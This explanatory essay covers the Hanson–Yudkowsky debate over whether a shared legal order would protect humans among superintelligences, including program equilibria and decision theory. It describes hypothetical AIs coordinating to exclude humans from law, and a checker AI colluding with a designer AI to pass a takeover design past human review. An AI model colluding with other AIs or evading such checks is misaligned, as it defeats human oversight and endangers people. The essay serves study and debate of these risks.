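# Would superintelligences bargain humans out? Hanson's shared legal order and Yudkowsky's reply

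## Hanson's case: the law that keeps peace among AIs would protect humans

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of artificial intelligence, have disagreed since 2008 about whether law could protect humans in a world full of AIs more capable than any person. Hanson expects these AIs to need property and contract law to keep the peace among themselves. He argues that the same law would cover humans, who could then live on what they own even when nobody wants to buy their labour. Yudkowsky replies that the AIs could make reliable agreements with one another that humans cannot join, and would leave humans out.

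The exchange grew out of a longer debate on Overcoming Bias, a blog both men wrote for at the time. The debate was about "foom", their word for a very fast rise in AI capability through self-improvement. A foom is local if one project goes through it alone, and nonlocal if many AIs rise together. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson recalled Yudkowsky's main scenario as a change so fast and so concentrated in one place that people could influence it only beforehand. Hanson thought this possible but much less likely than Yudkowsky did, because most innovation arrives in many small steps.

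A local foom could produce a singleton, a single agent or unified group that controls the main decisions. A nonlocal foom, or slower progress spread over many firms, would more likely produce a multipolar world, in which several AIs or groups hold comparable power. Hanson's legal argument applies only to the multipolar world. A singleton would have no rivals to keep the peace with, so it would not need a law that binds it, and the fate of humans would depend on what it wants.

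### Selfish agents and the cost of policing

In *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, posted on 9 December 2008, Hanson answered a complaint Yudkowsky had made the day before. Yudkowsky thought Hanson's models treated future AIs as cheap and numerous humans, when the important consequences would come from redesigning their minds. Hanson found this odd, since critics usually tell economists that the agents in their models are too unlike humans. In a simple economic model, agents are selfish, live forever, know everything and make no mistakes, and every deal between them holds.

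Yudkowsky also wrote that an economy of truly selfish humans would fall apart, or at least need vastly more policing, because evolved habits of group cooperation hold the real one together. Hanson replied that economists understand quite well how wholly selfish creatures cooperate. They might have to spend somewhat more on policing than people do, but not vastly more, and a global economy could survive the expense. If he is right, AIs that care nothing for each other could still live under law. Hanson's post includes no model or estimate of the extra policing, so his claim about its size rests on his appeal to what economists understand.

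Hanson then asked how AIs might differ from the agents in the models. They could copy themselves, keep backups and run at different speeds. They might buy and sell parts of minds. They might also let others inspect their mental workings, to show that they are committed to an action or believe what they say. Hanson thought such inspection had a limit, because an AI that expects others to inspect its beliefs may move the deception into the process that forms them. Inspectors might therefore want an audit trail of where the beliefs came from. He saw this openness as another factor that makes cooperation among AIs easier to explain.

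One reader objected that Hanson moved too casually from biological humans to self-modifying AIs while assuming that the AIs would keep their makers' property rights. This is a good objection, because even if selfish AIs would need some law, they might not keep ours.

### The ancients and the retirees

Hanson discussed the survival of old property claims in *Two Visions of Heritage*, which he posted the same day. He pictured "ancients", minds from an earlier era living on at the margins of a far richer world. He was thinking of "ems", emulations of particular human brains that run on computers and need not die of old age. Hanson thought the ancients could not own most of that world, because nobody would enforce a system that granted most future income to a few of them. Nobody today would enforce a system in which a few consortiums owned every word and charged for its use, which is partly why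 no such system exists. But future people would probably enforce limited rights, such as rights to land or sunlight, just to keep the peace among themselves. Even unproductive ancients would then receive a tiny fraction of future income, which would be plenty to live on.

A tiny fraction could be enough. Suppose, for illustration, that total output grows ten-thousandfold while the human share falls to one thousandth. Humans together would still receive ten times what the whole world produces today.

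Yudkowsky, commenting on the post, asked how, step by step, a poor majority of AIs would throw out a legal system that favoured the ancients, and Hanson said he would consider writing about it. The question matters because, if AIs can act together to cancel large claims, we need an explanation of why they wouldn't cancel small ones too.

Hanson gave part of his explanation in an October 2009 post on whether people should want future robots to have good values or good law. Most of his law and economics students had told him they would like weak robots of low status, and some two dozen experts at a workshop had mostly agreed that robots must have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the larger point. Imagine, he wrote, that you had to leave your country and choose another. You would look for a place where people wanted your skills, sold good things cheaply and kept theft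 and violence in check. You would hardly look for a nation of short, sickly people, or choose one by its answers to a survey of values. If you were retiring, the demand for your skills would matter less, but you would still want low prices and safety.

He applied the comparison to two periods. While robots are not vastly more capable than people, people should want them to be as able and law-abiding as possible, because they will be trading partners. Once robots are far ahead, humans are like the retiree, with some savings but little to sell, and they need the robots to respect property rights. Hanson added the condition that the robots must keep the peace with humans through the same law that they use to keep the peace among themselves. This is a shared legal order, one system of property and contract law that binds both AIs and humans.

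Hanson noticed one weakness in the comparison. He wrote that natives of a democracy that admits many immigrants might worry that the newcomers could vote to overturn the law under which the natives prosper. Robots that outnumber humans would raise the same worry. Another weakness is that a retiree abroad can move again if the country turns hostile, but humans might have nowhere else to go.

### Why majorities seldom rob minorities

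Many of the comments on the October post were about extermination. Hanson replied the next day in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, quoting a passage from his *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994). That paper described an economy of "uploads", an earlier name for ems, in which cheap copying drives wages down while total wealth rises. It advised people to accept uploads, or at worst to tax them, and not to segregate them. In the quoted passage, Hanson asks why short people do not rise up tonight and kill all the tall ones. He answers that they could if they organised, but blond people might be the victims next week, nobody knows where it would end, and some of a short person's best friends are tall.

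The 2009 post explains what deters a large majority from agreeing to take everything a small group owns, such as today's retirees. Organising the attack takes a lot of effort, so the group must be rich enough to make it worthwhile. A successful attack also makes the next one easier to organise, so everyone in the majority has more reason to fear becoming a later victim. A group with many ties to the rest of society is even harder to attack, because its members hear of the plan early, retaliate and propose other victims, and their friends and trading partners would suffer from their loss.

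Another writer, who had doubted Hanson, worked through the same reasoning in *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. It begins with a simple test for when a stronger party gains by taking a weaker party's property. Let *V* be the value of the property to the taker, *C* the cost of taking it, and *P* the value of whatever the owner would produce with it. Taking pays when

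*V* − *C* > *P*.

Once AIs do every job better and more cheaply than people, *P* falls towards zero, and only the cost of taking protects the owner. That cost is close to zero between one powerful AI and one human, but the essay argues that it is much higher when there are many of each. It treats law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. Anyone who wants to break that commitment must recruit a majority of the enforcers without being reported, and the plot becomes easier to detect as it grows. Neither this difficulty nor the fear of being the next target depends on anything specific to humans.

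Majorities may also leave retirees alone out of compassion and conformity, which may be peculiar to humans. The writer therefore looked at groups that most people would not mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities, and judged that the law still protects them a good deal. This is thin support for an important point, since the writer admitted to not having studied the matter closely. A reader of Hanson's post disputed the premise that mass killing is rare, and Hanson himself granted in 1994 that violence is more common between groups that live apart. Another objection in the comments was that minds that think thousands of times faster than people could have a plan under way before any human heard of it. That would undermine the early warning Hanson counted on, but each AI would still have the same reason to fear the others.

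The LessWrong essay also gives the best reason for a single law. People can coordinate without talking if one option, called a Schelling point, stands out to all of them. The line between humans and AIs could become a Schelling point. If every AI expects the others to side with AIs, none of them has to risk recruiting conspirators. And if no equally clear line divides the AIs themselves, they can treat robbing humans as a one-time exception and worry less about being next. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* concludes that humans would be safer among a great variety of robots and human-robot mixtures, and that separate legal systems for humans and AIs would be a terrible design.

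Hanson later gave the argument a more practical form in *Chalmers Reply #2*, a response to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had written about the arrival of superintelligence. He proposed strongly enforcing retirement and bequest contracts, with which an older generation saves for its old age and pays the next one to keep up particular loyalties. He argued that once such contracts were firmly established in legal practice, descendants would hesitate to break them for fear that contract law as a whole would start to break down. He accepted that this might not work in every scenario, but he thought it far easier than Chalmers's ideal of proving that AIs, and every system they go on to build, will always have benign values.

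### The premises, one at a time

Hanson never set the argument out as a list. It rests on four claims:

- AIs in a multipolar world will need law among themselves.
- The law they use will be the one that also covers humans.
- Humans will own something when AIs overtake them.
- Honouring what humans own will cost AIs little.

*The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, a 2024 University of Oxford lecture abstract, gives a reason to doubt that AIs would need law, even if they had conflicting aims and comparable power. It traces the value of governing people by rules to human weaknesses: people have limited information, play favourites, and struggle to coordinate spontaneously on a large scale. Agents without those weaknesses have less reason to value the rule of law. Better memory and less bias would not remove a conflict over who gets a piece of land, so a way to settle disputes would still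 be useful. Ease of coordination is a bigger problem for Hanson, because the difficulty of coordinating is also what deters robbery in his account.

Hanson presents a shared law for humans and AIs more as a condition than as a prediction. He asks people to bring it about by integrating AIs into existing institutions from the start. He is confident they can do so because he expects change to be gradual. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay for the magazine Quillette, he described the most likely future as lawful capitalism, in which many organisations supply many competing AIs, and observed that most change over the past century has been lawful and peaceful.

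In the same essay, Hanson warns that most people might not own what they need for a prosperous retirement. He divides the world into the AIs, the people who own AIs or the things AIs need (hardware, energy, patents, land), and everyone else. Almost everyone today belongs to the last group. If AI suddenly took most jobs, they would lose most of their wealth along with their wages, and without sufficient charity most humans might starve. His remedy is insurance that pays out of a worldwide portfolio of AI-related assets if such a sudden job loss occurs. Even a legal order that protects property perfectly doesn't help people who have none, so most people's safety depends on arrangements that they or their benefactors would have to make beforehand.

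The claim that AIs would lose little by honouring human property holds for savings and small plots of land. A reader of *Chalmers Reply #2* thought of a harder case, in which a large population of AIs might vote to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal and feeds fires. They would offer to support the humans already alive and charge later ones the market price for air. No AI would be stealing anything, but humans need a whole planet kept within narrow limits of temperature and chemistry, and that could cost AIs much more than the market value of what humans own.

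Timing is also a problem, because humans own nearly everything when AIs overtake them, and their claims are then the large kind that Hanson said in 2008 nobody would enforce. Those claims become cheap to honour only after AIs have built up their own wealth. Hanson expects this to happen within the law, as AIs save more patiently, produce more and take advantage of owners who cannot follow what their AI managers are doing. Until then, humans would have a great deal worth taking and be less and less able to defend it.

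### Incentives or built-in obedience

An early objection is that the approach assumes what it should explain. A commenter on the October 2009 post wrote that if engineers can build robots to value obeying the law, they can presumably give them other values too. Making an AI law-abiding would then be another alignment problem, part of getting AIs to pursue what people intend, and law would offer no way around it.

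Hanson argues that an AI needs no special values to obey the law. In the 2023 essay, he wrote that economists think people are deterred from breaking the law or starting revolutions to seize others' property mainly by the threat of legal punishment and social disapproval, and by the fear that one such revolution would make another easier. Altruism and morality matter less, in their view. An AI with strange goals would obey for the same reasons, provided that others can detect and punish its offences. This helps people who did not build the AI, because they can check whether it kept a contract more easily than they can check what it values. Hanson grants that the threat might not always work, and that a coalition of AIs and their allies might seize human assets, after which most humans might die.

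In 2025 the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues instead proposed law-following AI, under which developers would design AI agents to obey a suitable body of law. They accept that obedience is a technical problem and try to solve it before anyone deploys the agent. Their approach would fail if training did not make agents disposed to obey the law, whereas Hanson's order would fail if the enforcers stopped enforcing it. The two could support each other, since a robbery is harder to organise when many AIs refuse on principle to join it. Others have worked on the incentives. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose contract, property and tort rights for AIs, and Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that AIs that own property would hesitate to undermine confidence in property rights.

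Punishment can restrain a single AI or a small group, but not the majority that does the punishing. If that majority consists of AIs, only their fear of one another keeps them from rewriting the law at human expense. The strength of that fear depends on how hard it would be for AIs to agree on a single exception to the law. In a December 2008 comment on Hanson's post, Yudkowsky wrote that they would have no trouble at all. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page in the online companion to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, gives much the same answer.

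## Yudkowsky's reply: an agreement that humans cannot join

Yudkowsky first gave his reply in blog comments in December 2008 and has restated it several times since. The early versions are mostly about how easily AIs would cooperate, while the later ones explain why humans could not take part.

### The comments of December 2008

Yudkowsky first made this argument in a comment on Hanson's post *Wrapping Up*. If AIs have no innate drive to treasure sentient life, he wrote, then writing humans out of the system would be a "trivial coordination problem" and a great benefit to every AI. He described the humans as defenceless, noncontributing and "statue-slow". His 8 December post explains "statue-slow". Neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors, and he saw no physical barrier to running a brain a million times faster. For such a mind, one minute of human time would last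 almost two years.

Hanson answered that most economists would disagree with Yudkowsky about where coordination comes from. Evolved habits help people cooperate in small groups, so wholly selfish creatures would have to work harder at it there. Large-scale cooperation depends on institutions, and he thought selfish creatures would find it just as easy. He concluded that AIs would want to protect those institutions, and that it was "far from easy" to organise the extermination of humans without damaging the institutions too. He also asked why an AI that nobody had designed to be friendly must be wholly selfish.

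Yudkowsky went further in a comment on *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, the post in which Hanson defended the economists' view of selfish agents. Yudkowsky explained that his earlier remark about selfishness wrecking the economy referred to selfish humans, who have short attention spans and struggle to keep the people they hire honest. An AI, he argued, could watch all its investments at once and inspect the source code of its advisers. He feared nonlocal fooms because the AIs would have "no trouble coordinating to cut the legacy humans out" of their legal systems.

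Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that selfish AIs could cooperate well, and Hanson had listed the ability to reveal one's mind as a reason to expect this. They disagreed about what AIs would use that ability for. In Hanson's account, robbers hold back partly because each fears being the next victim. That fear would mostly disappear if AIs could read in one another's code that they would rob only humans. Yudkowsky did not spell this out in 2008, and Hanson's reply, as printed in the debate book, addressed only the part of Yudkowsky's comment about AIs that redesign themselves.

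### The post on rebellion

Yudkowsky also asked that week how poor AIs would overturn a legal system that favoured the "ancients", Hanson's minds from an earlier era. Hanson's later writing suggests that the AIs would cancel the large claims and stop when the remaining ones were not worth the effort of organising. How much property is safe then depends on how easily AIs can organise. If it takes them almost no effort, as Yudkowsky believed, hardly any holding is too small to be worth taking.

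Hanson had said he would consider a post on "rebellion against legacies", but he seems never to have written one, and none appears in the later chapters of the debate book. His October 2009 post *Prefer Law to Values*, which compares humans to retirees abroad, mentions revolt only in passing. He wrote that very unhappy immigrants might attempt it, and that a law acceptable to both sides would let robots settle disputes with people without revolution.

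Hanson said more about prevention in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, an April 2010 post. He argued that modern ways of preventing war and theft depend much less on empathy than on making commitments and monitoring important acts. He said that to live in peace with strange and powerful creatures, people should mix with them, so that many natural alliances include members of both groups. He also repeated his condition that both groups live under the same institutions.

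A reader of that post doubted that AIs would accept this. The reader thought they would probably want to live apart from humans, because they would do best in very different surroundings. They would also, in the reader's view, invent institutions suited to their own minds, in which humans would find it very hard to participate. Hanson replied that law, trade and treaties had kept the peace with powerful foreigners much better than attempts to change their values, and that such institutions could work for creatures that weren't human. But everyone who has signed a treaty was human, so history offers little evidence about what happens when one party cannot understand the terms.

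Hanson kept his conditions in *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about a society of brain emulations ("ems"). A critical commentary on the book at Econlib (2016), an economics website, quotes his argument that ems "may be reluctant" to expropriate or exterminate ordinary humans if both rely on the same or closely connected legal, financial and political systems, and if many ems keep direct social ties to humans. The critic thought this argument much weaker than it looks. It is probably weaker still for AIs designed from scratch, because they wouldn't begin with human friends and relatives as ems would.

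### Twenty superintelligences and humanity

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a long numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Points 34 and 35 are about cooperation among AIs. He did not name Hanson in either, but point 34 applies directly to Hanson's proposal.

In it, Yudkowsky imagined 20 superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity. He thought this system had an obvious equilibrium in which the 20 cooperate with one another but not with humanity. An equilibrium here means an arrangement that no party gains by leaving on its own. He wrote that humans cannot take part in such schemes because, for example, they cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

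This matters even if the superintelligences can predict humans. Suppose an AI offers a group of people a deal. If the people cannot tell an AI that will keep its word from a skilful liar, they will treat both the same way, and the AI gains nothing by being honest. Another superintelligence could tell the difference and would cooperate only with the honest AI, so the AI gains by being honest with it.

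Point 34 is a short assertion, and Yudkowsky did not argue there that the equilibrium he described is the only one. A game can have many equilibria, and the 20 superintelligences might instead settle on one in which they leave humans some property.

### The paperclips and the staples

Point 35 concerns a different hope, that people could stay safe by having AIs check each other. Yudkowsky expected this to stop working once the AIs could coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, or even about what that code probably is. He thought a group of sufficiently intelligent agents could probably behave as a single agent.

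In his example, people ask one AI to design nanosystems, which are molecule-sized machines, and a second AI to check the designs. They don't know that the designer's only goal is to make staples and the checker's only goal is to make paperclips. Suppose the designer submits a design that would let it take over the world. If the checker reports the danger, people will reject the design. If the checker stays quiet and the designer takes everything, the universe fills with staples, which are worthless to the checker. The checker therefore has no reason to help the designer, which is what the people are counting on.

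The designer can change the checker's mind by committing to give half the universe to any agent that checks its designs and lets them through. The designer doesn't need to know that the checker wants paperclips, because half the universe is useful for almost any goal.

An ordinary promise of this kind would be worthless, since the designer no longer needs the checker once people have built the machines. Yudkowsky's answer relies on logical decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if setting the output of a decision procedure that others may be predicting. If the designer were an agent that would break the promise, the checker would have foreseen this and reported the design, so the designer does better by being an agent that keeps its promise. The checker can rely on the promise because it can verify the reasoning that produced it. A human checker might hear the same offer but could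 not verify the reasoning behind it, and Yudkowsky noted that this requirement rules out human-level intelligences.

A small calculation (not Yudkowsky's) shows how sure the checker must be. Let *p* be the probability that the designer pays, and *r* the share of the universe that the checker expects to get if it reports the design. If the checker values resources in proportion to their amount, staying quiet pays when

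*p*/2 > *r*.

A checker that expects a thousandth of the universe for its honesty would take the deal if *p*, the probability that the promise is kept, were above one in five hundred. The deal can therefore appeal even to a checker that strongly doubts the promise. But people can influence *r*, the reward for an honest report. A checker that expects a large reward, or that gets little extra value from owning half a universe, would need a much more reliable promise.

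Yudkowsky added a second version that needs no logical decision theory. The designer buries code for a new superintelligence in its design, and that superintelligence will divide the universe between the designer and the checker. A superhuman checker can see from the code that it will get its half. Neither AI has to keep a promise later, because the new superintelligence carries out the division. However, the designer must know how to build a superintelligence that reliably does what the two AIs want, and people have not solved that problem for their own AIs.

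In both versions, the two AIs have secret goals that conflict with what people want. A checker that shared its makers' goals would report the design. The example is a good reason not to rely on one untrustworthy AI to police another, but it doesn't show that a trustworthy checker would join the conspiracy.

### The lawyers' objection

Quora co-founder Adam D'Angelo later asked Yudkowsky on Twitter for the strongest arguments against a more hopeful outcome. In D'Angelo's scenario, strong AI is widely accessible, and a balance of power among AI systems, or among humans who use them, keeps the law in force. Yudkowsky replied that superintelligences could do "logical handshakes", agreements that rest on reasoning about each other's decisions, or could jointly build minds that they all trust. They would form a "natural coalition" that excludes mammals, and the balance of power would hold only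 among its members.

D'Angelo objected that much the same is true of lawyers. Prosecutors and defence lawyers share a jargon and deal with each other far more often than with the citizens they represent, yet the legal system mostly works. Yudkowsky answered that even all the lawyers together cannot casually exterminate everyone else. D'Angelo thought they would not want to even if they could, since it would leave them worse off and go against their values. Yudkowsky agreed that many lawyers would not want to, but said that building even one AI like that is the alignment problem. Without a solution, a coalition of AIs would have no practical interest in protecting humans.

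The discussion then turned to why AIs would want humans dead at all. Yudkowsky's side offered three possible reasons: humans might build rival superintelligences, the AIs might boil the oceans to cool an early burst of computation, or the AIs might use the atoms in human bodies. The other side answered that stopping people from building rivals seems much easier than killing everyone, and that AIs able to boil the oceans could probably preserve humanity easily.

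Lawyers cooperate in ways that outsiders cannot follow, yet most outsiders keep their property. To explain why AIs would be different, Yudkowsky had to appeal to the AIs' overwhelming power and indifference to humans.

### The 2025 version and the city of mice

Yudkowsky and Soares gave the fullest version in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, their 2025 book. They leave open whether there will be many comparable AIs. A single AI might make a breakthrough and dominate its competitors. Several AIs might jointly build one successor that represents their combined goals, or find a way to fuse their minds and avoid wasteful competition. They call the question hard to settle, and add that a plan that requires many AIs to struggle to coordinate "is not off to a good start". Two of their three routes to a single AI are agreements between AIs. If AIs can make such agreements, a multipolar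 world might peacefully become a singleton, which would have no rivals and so no need for law among them.

They then suppose that many AIs do remain, and describe three ways these AIs could come to trust each other. The AIs might inspect each other's minds to check for honesty. If that proves too hard, they might redesign themselves so that others can easily see they are trustworthy. Or they might jointly oversee the building of a third AI that both sides trust to represent them. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that redesign may seem like a lot of trouble, but think it could be worthwhile because guaranteed promises would make many new deals possible.

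Yudkowsky and Soares use the jointly built AI to show why humans could not join the agreement. Humans could neither propose a trustworthy design nor tell a fair proposal from one that would cheat them. A mind with enough skill might reliably spot swindlers, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it extremely unlikely that humans have that much skill. They also dismiss the idea of enhancing humans enough to compete with superintelligences.

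Their last argument does not depend on this technology. They imagine a city whose founders declare that mice will make all the big decisions, by running over a board with options written on it. By law, the mice also own most of the property. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the humans in the city would end up with almost all the real power. They argue that one can predict this without knowing when the revolution will come or what form the next government will take, because the starting arrangement is so unstable. They accept that such a prediction is not certain.

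Hanson could agree with much of this. He, too, expected that nobody would keep enforcing a system that gives most of the world's income to a weak minority. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the mice would lose most of the city, but Hanson's argument requires only that they keep a few small plots. He could also reply that mice cannot understand or keep a contract. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he wrote that trade and law require only that the parties know what behaviour to expect and speak languages the others can translate. Humans meet that condition today, but Yudkowsky argues that they would not meet the stricter one that superintelligences could set for each other.

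### Three claims

Yudkowsky's reply combines three claims, none of which implies the next. The first is that AIs can make binding agreements with each other. If they can't, each AI still has to fear being the next victim, and Hanson's deterrent works as he described.

The second claim is that humans cannot take part. This is most plausible if people have to judge a superintelligence's code themselves. An AI could judge the code for them, but they would need to know that this AI was on their side.

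The third claim is that AIs would therefore exclude humans from the law's protection. This does not follow from the other two, because an agreement can protect someone who had no part in making it. Parents can set up a trust for a baby who cannot read it. They do so because they care about the baby, but Yudkowsky's 2008 comment was explicitly about AIs with no such concern for humans.

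## How AIs could verify each other's promises

Yudkowsky's reply works only if AIs can make promises that other AIs can check. Game theorists study this with a simple model in which each player submits a program to act for them, and each program can read the other's code.

### Programs that read each other's code

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Take these payoffs, with A's listed first:

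| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the players submit programs instead of moves. Each program reads the other's source code and then cooperates or defects. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

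One of his programs compares the other's code with its own, cooperates if the two texts are identical, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each earns 3. If one switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects, and the player who switched earns at most 1. Cooperation is therefore stable, even though the players meet only once and no court enforces anything.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that this equilibrium is very fragile. Two slightly different versions of the program defect against each other. The code of AIs from different companies would hardly ever match character for character, so they would need a test that depends on what the other program does.

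### A proof without an infinite regress

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a program called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DUPOC searches for a mathematical proof, at most *k* characters long, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. No opponent can exploit DUPOC as long as its proof system is sound, meaning it proves only true statements.

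Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough. This is hard to predict, because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to require a proof that the other can prove that the first can prove, and so on without end. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the programs would do, around 95% guessed that the proof search would fail and both would defect.

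The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write C for "both programs cooperate" and □C for "C has a proof". Löb's theorem is that if a system can prove □C → C (if C has a proof, then C is true), it can also prove C. Anyone who reads the two programs can prove □C → C, because each program looks for such a proof and cooperates when it finds one. Leaving aside limits on length, the argument then runs as follows:

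1. Logicians know how to construct a sentence Ψ that refers to itself and means "if Ψ has a proof, then both programs cooperate". In symbols, Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → C).
2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove □Ψ. From Ψ and □Ψ together it can prove C. Therefore □Ψ → □C.
3. If C has a proof, the programs find it and cooperate, so □C → C. Combined with step 2, this gives □Ψ → C.
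4. By step 1, □Ψ → C is equivalent to Ψ. The steps so far therefore amount to a proof of Ψ.
5. Since Ψ now has a proof, □Ψ is true, and by step 3 C is true as well. Both programs cooperate.

The argument takes a finite number of lines. Ψ refers to itself directly, so neither program has to follow an endless chain of reasoning about the other.

Real programs cannot search forever, so the proof must be short enough to find. Critch proved a bounded version of the theorem in 2019. It requires a proof system that can prove, for every *k* above some threshold, that a proof of cooperation no longer than *k* would lead to cooperation. The system must also be able to write large numbers compactly and check its own proofs with limited effort. Critch and colleagues assumed that this effort grows in proportion to the length of the proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game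 Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) does not need that assumption. It proves for one particular system that the effort grows no faster than a polynomial, and that this is enough for the bounded theorem to hold. Its proofs are in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

The bounded theorem guarantees that some *k* is large enough but doesn't give its value. A blind search through all possible proofs would also take far too long. Critch and colleagues note that both programs could finish almost at once if they tried the known proof first.

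Reading code can also prevent cooperation. Critch and colleagues describe a program called CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. By the same argument, two copies of CUPOD each prove that the other will defect, so both defect. Duclaux and colleagues showed that when DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. So even AIs that can read each other's code perfectly will cooperate only if they follow suitable rules.

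### Cooperation without a commitment

A submitted program is a commitment because the player cannot change it after the other player has read it. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligences would not need such a commitment if they used logical decision theory. He and Soares set out a version of this theory in their 2017 paper "Functional Decision Theory".

Suppose two copies of an AI play the prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms. If the AI considers only what its own move will cause, it treats the other copy's move as fixed and defects. The other copy reasons the same way, so each gets 1 point. With functional decision theory, the AI chooses the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results, counting every place where that procedure runs. The procedure runs in both rooms, so "cooperate" gives each copy 3 points and "defect" gives each copy 1. Both copies therefore cooperate without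 a signed agreement.

The players need not be copies if each one's choice depends on a good prediction of the other's. Suppose the other player's move will match the AI's with probability *q*, whichever move the AI makes. Cooperating is then worth 3*q* on average, and defecting is worth *q* + 5(1 − *q*). Cooperation pays when

3*q* > 5 − 4*q*,

which means that *q* must be above 5/7, or about 71%. With these payoffs, a fairly good predictor is enough. But if the other player would make the same move whatever the AI did, defecting would still be better. Philosophers who think that only the effects of an act matter would defect even against a copy.

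Yudkowsky has suggested that a superintelligence could model a range of minds that another superintelligence might have, and cooperate if it expects enough cooperation in return. Both can gain from cooperating as long as their goals are not exact opposites, since even rivals for the same resources would lose by fighting over them. For this to work, each AI must predict the other well, and both must reason in this way.

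### Merging instead of promising

AIs could also avoid relying on promises by merging. In *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) compared two AIs with two companies that want to work together. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they lose opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but find it harder to make everyone inside the company act in its interest. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive for AIs, which could create a third AI to replace them.

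In 2019 Dai used this idea against Hanson's proposal. Suppose two AIs have utility functions U₁ and U₂, which give a numerical score to every outcome. They could build a successor that maximises

*w*U₁ + (1 − *w*)U₂,

where the weight *w* reflects their bargaining power. Dai argued that AIs able to do this would have no reason to keep the peace among themselves by law, and even less reason to use the same law as humans. Trying to preserve human legal institutions for their sake would then probably be futile.

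The two AIs could jointly oversee the building of the successor, as Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest, then gradually transfer their resources to it and shut down. Neither would have to rely on what the other did later.

In an example from the discussion of Dai's proposal, country A has a 90% chance of winning a war against country B, and the war would cost each of them a trillion dollars. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die that gives A the same chance of taking over B. But if A loses the roll and nothing binds it, A can start the war anyway. B's risk of conquest then rises from 90% to 99%, so B has good reason to refuse. A merger removes this problem because no separate A remains to break the agreement. The two countries would still have to agree on *w*, and Dai's proposal gives no rule for a fair split.

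Hanson found it implausible that AIs would be vastly better at coordination, writing that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". Two friends who both want to meet can still miss each other if they haven't agreed on a place. Dai thought most of the difficulty of coordination came from differences in values, as when employees shirk or managers fight for influence. Dai also argued that AI designers can explore many more kinds of mind than evolution did, and would favour those that coordinate well because coordination is a competitive advantage.

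Hanson is probably right that AIs with shared goals would still have practical problems, such as deciding who should do what and who needs to know what. But his legal argument depends on each AI's fear that the others will rob it next. A merged AI might be inefficient, but its parts would have no reason to rob each other.

It is less certain that AIs could merge like this, because a neural network may have no separate part that contains its utility function. Two AIs could not easily combine their goals if neither could locate its own. Dai replied that AIs with separable goals would have an advantage over the rest, so competition might favour them.

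### What each side must be able to see

Proof-based programs have trouble with neural networks too. DUPOC cooperates only with programs it can analyse, and Critch and colleagues note that it would not reward a cooperative opponent made of tangled "spaghetti code". Cooper and colleagues think it may be difficult or impossible to prove what a large neural network will do.

They therefore study programs that simulate their opponents instead. A simple version, which Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019, cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one of them cooperates outright and all the others copy it. If ε is 1%, the chain of simulations is about 100 programs long on average.

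With three or more players, each program would have to simulate at least two others, and the simulations could multiply without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which limits how deep the simulations go. The method works on programs that nobody understands, but it requires a working copy of each one, which an AI might not want to give a rival.

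Each side must also know that the code it has read is the code that will run. Duclaux and colleagues consider a game in which each player can always substitute a program that looks the same to the opponent but behaves differently. They prove that if the players don't choose their programs at random, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, such as mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Secure hardware can help, as when a phone proves its identity with a key that its main software cannot read, but the AIs would have to trust the hardware's maker. Testing is a poor substitute because an AI that recognises a test can behave differently afterwards.

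Even perfect transparency does not guarantee cooperation. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither player gains by switching alone. Tennenholtz proved that almost any division of the gains can be stable, provided each player gets at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent, which is 1 in the game above. For example, suitable programs could stabilize a deal in which A always cooperates and B cooperates half the time, giving A an average of 1.5 and B an average of 4.

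Duclaux and colleagues used simulations to see which equilibrium a population of programs would reach. They took eight simple programs, gave them payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, and let the more successful ones become more common. When the programs could identify their opponents exactly, every simulated population ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium.

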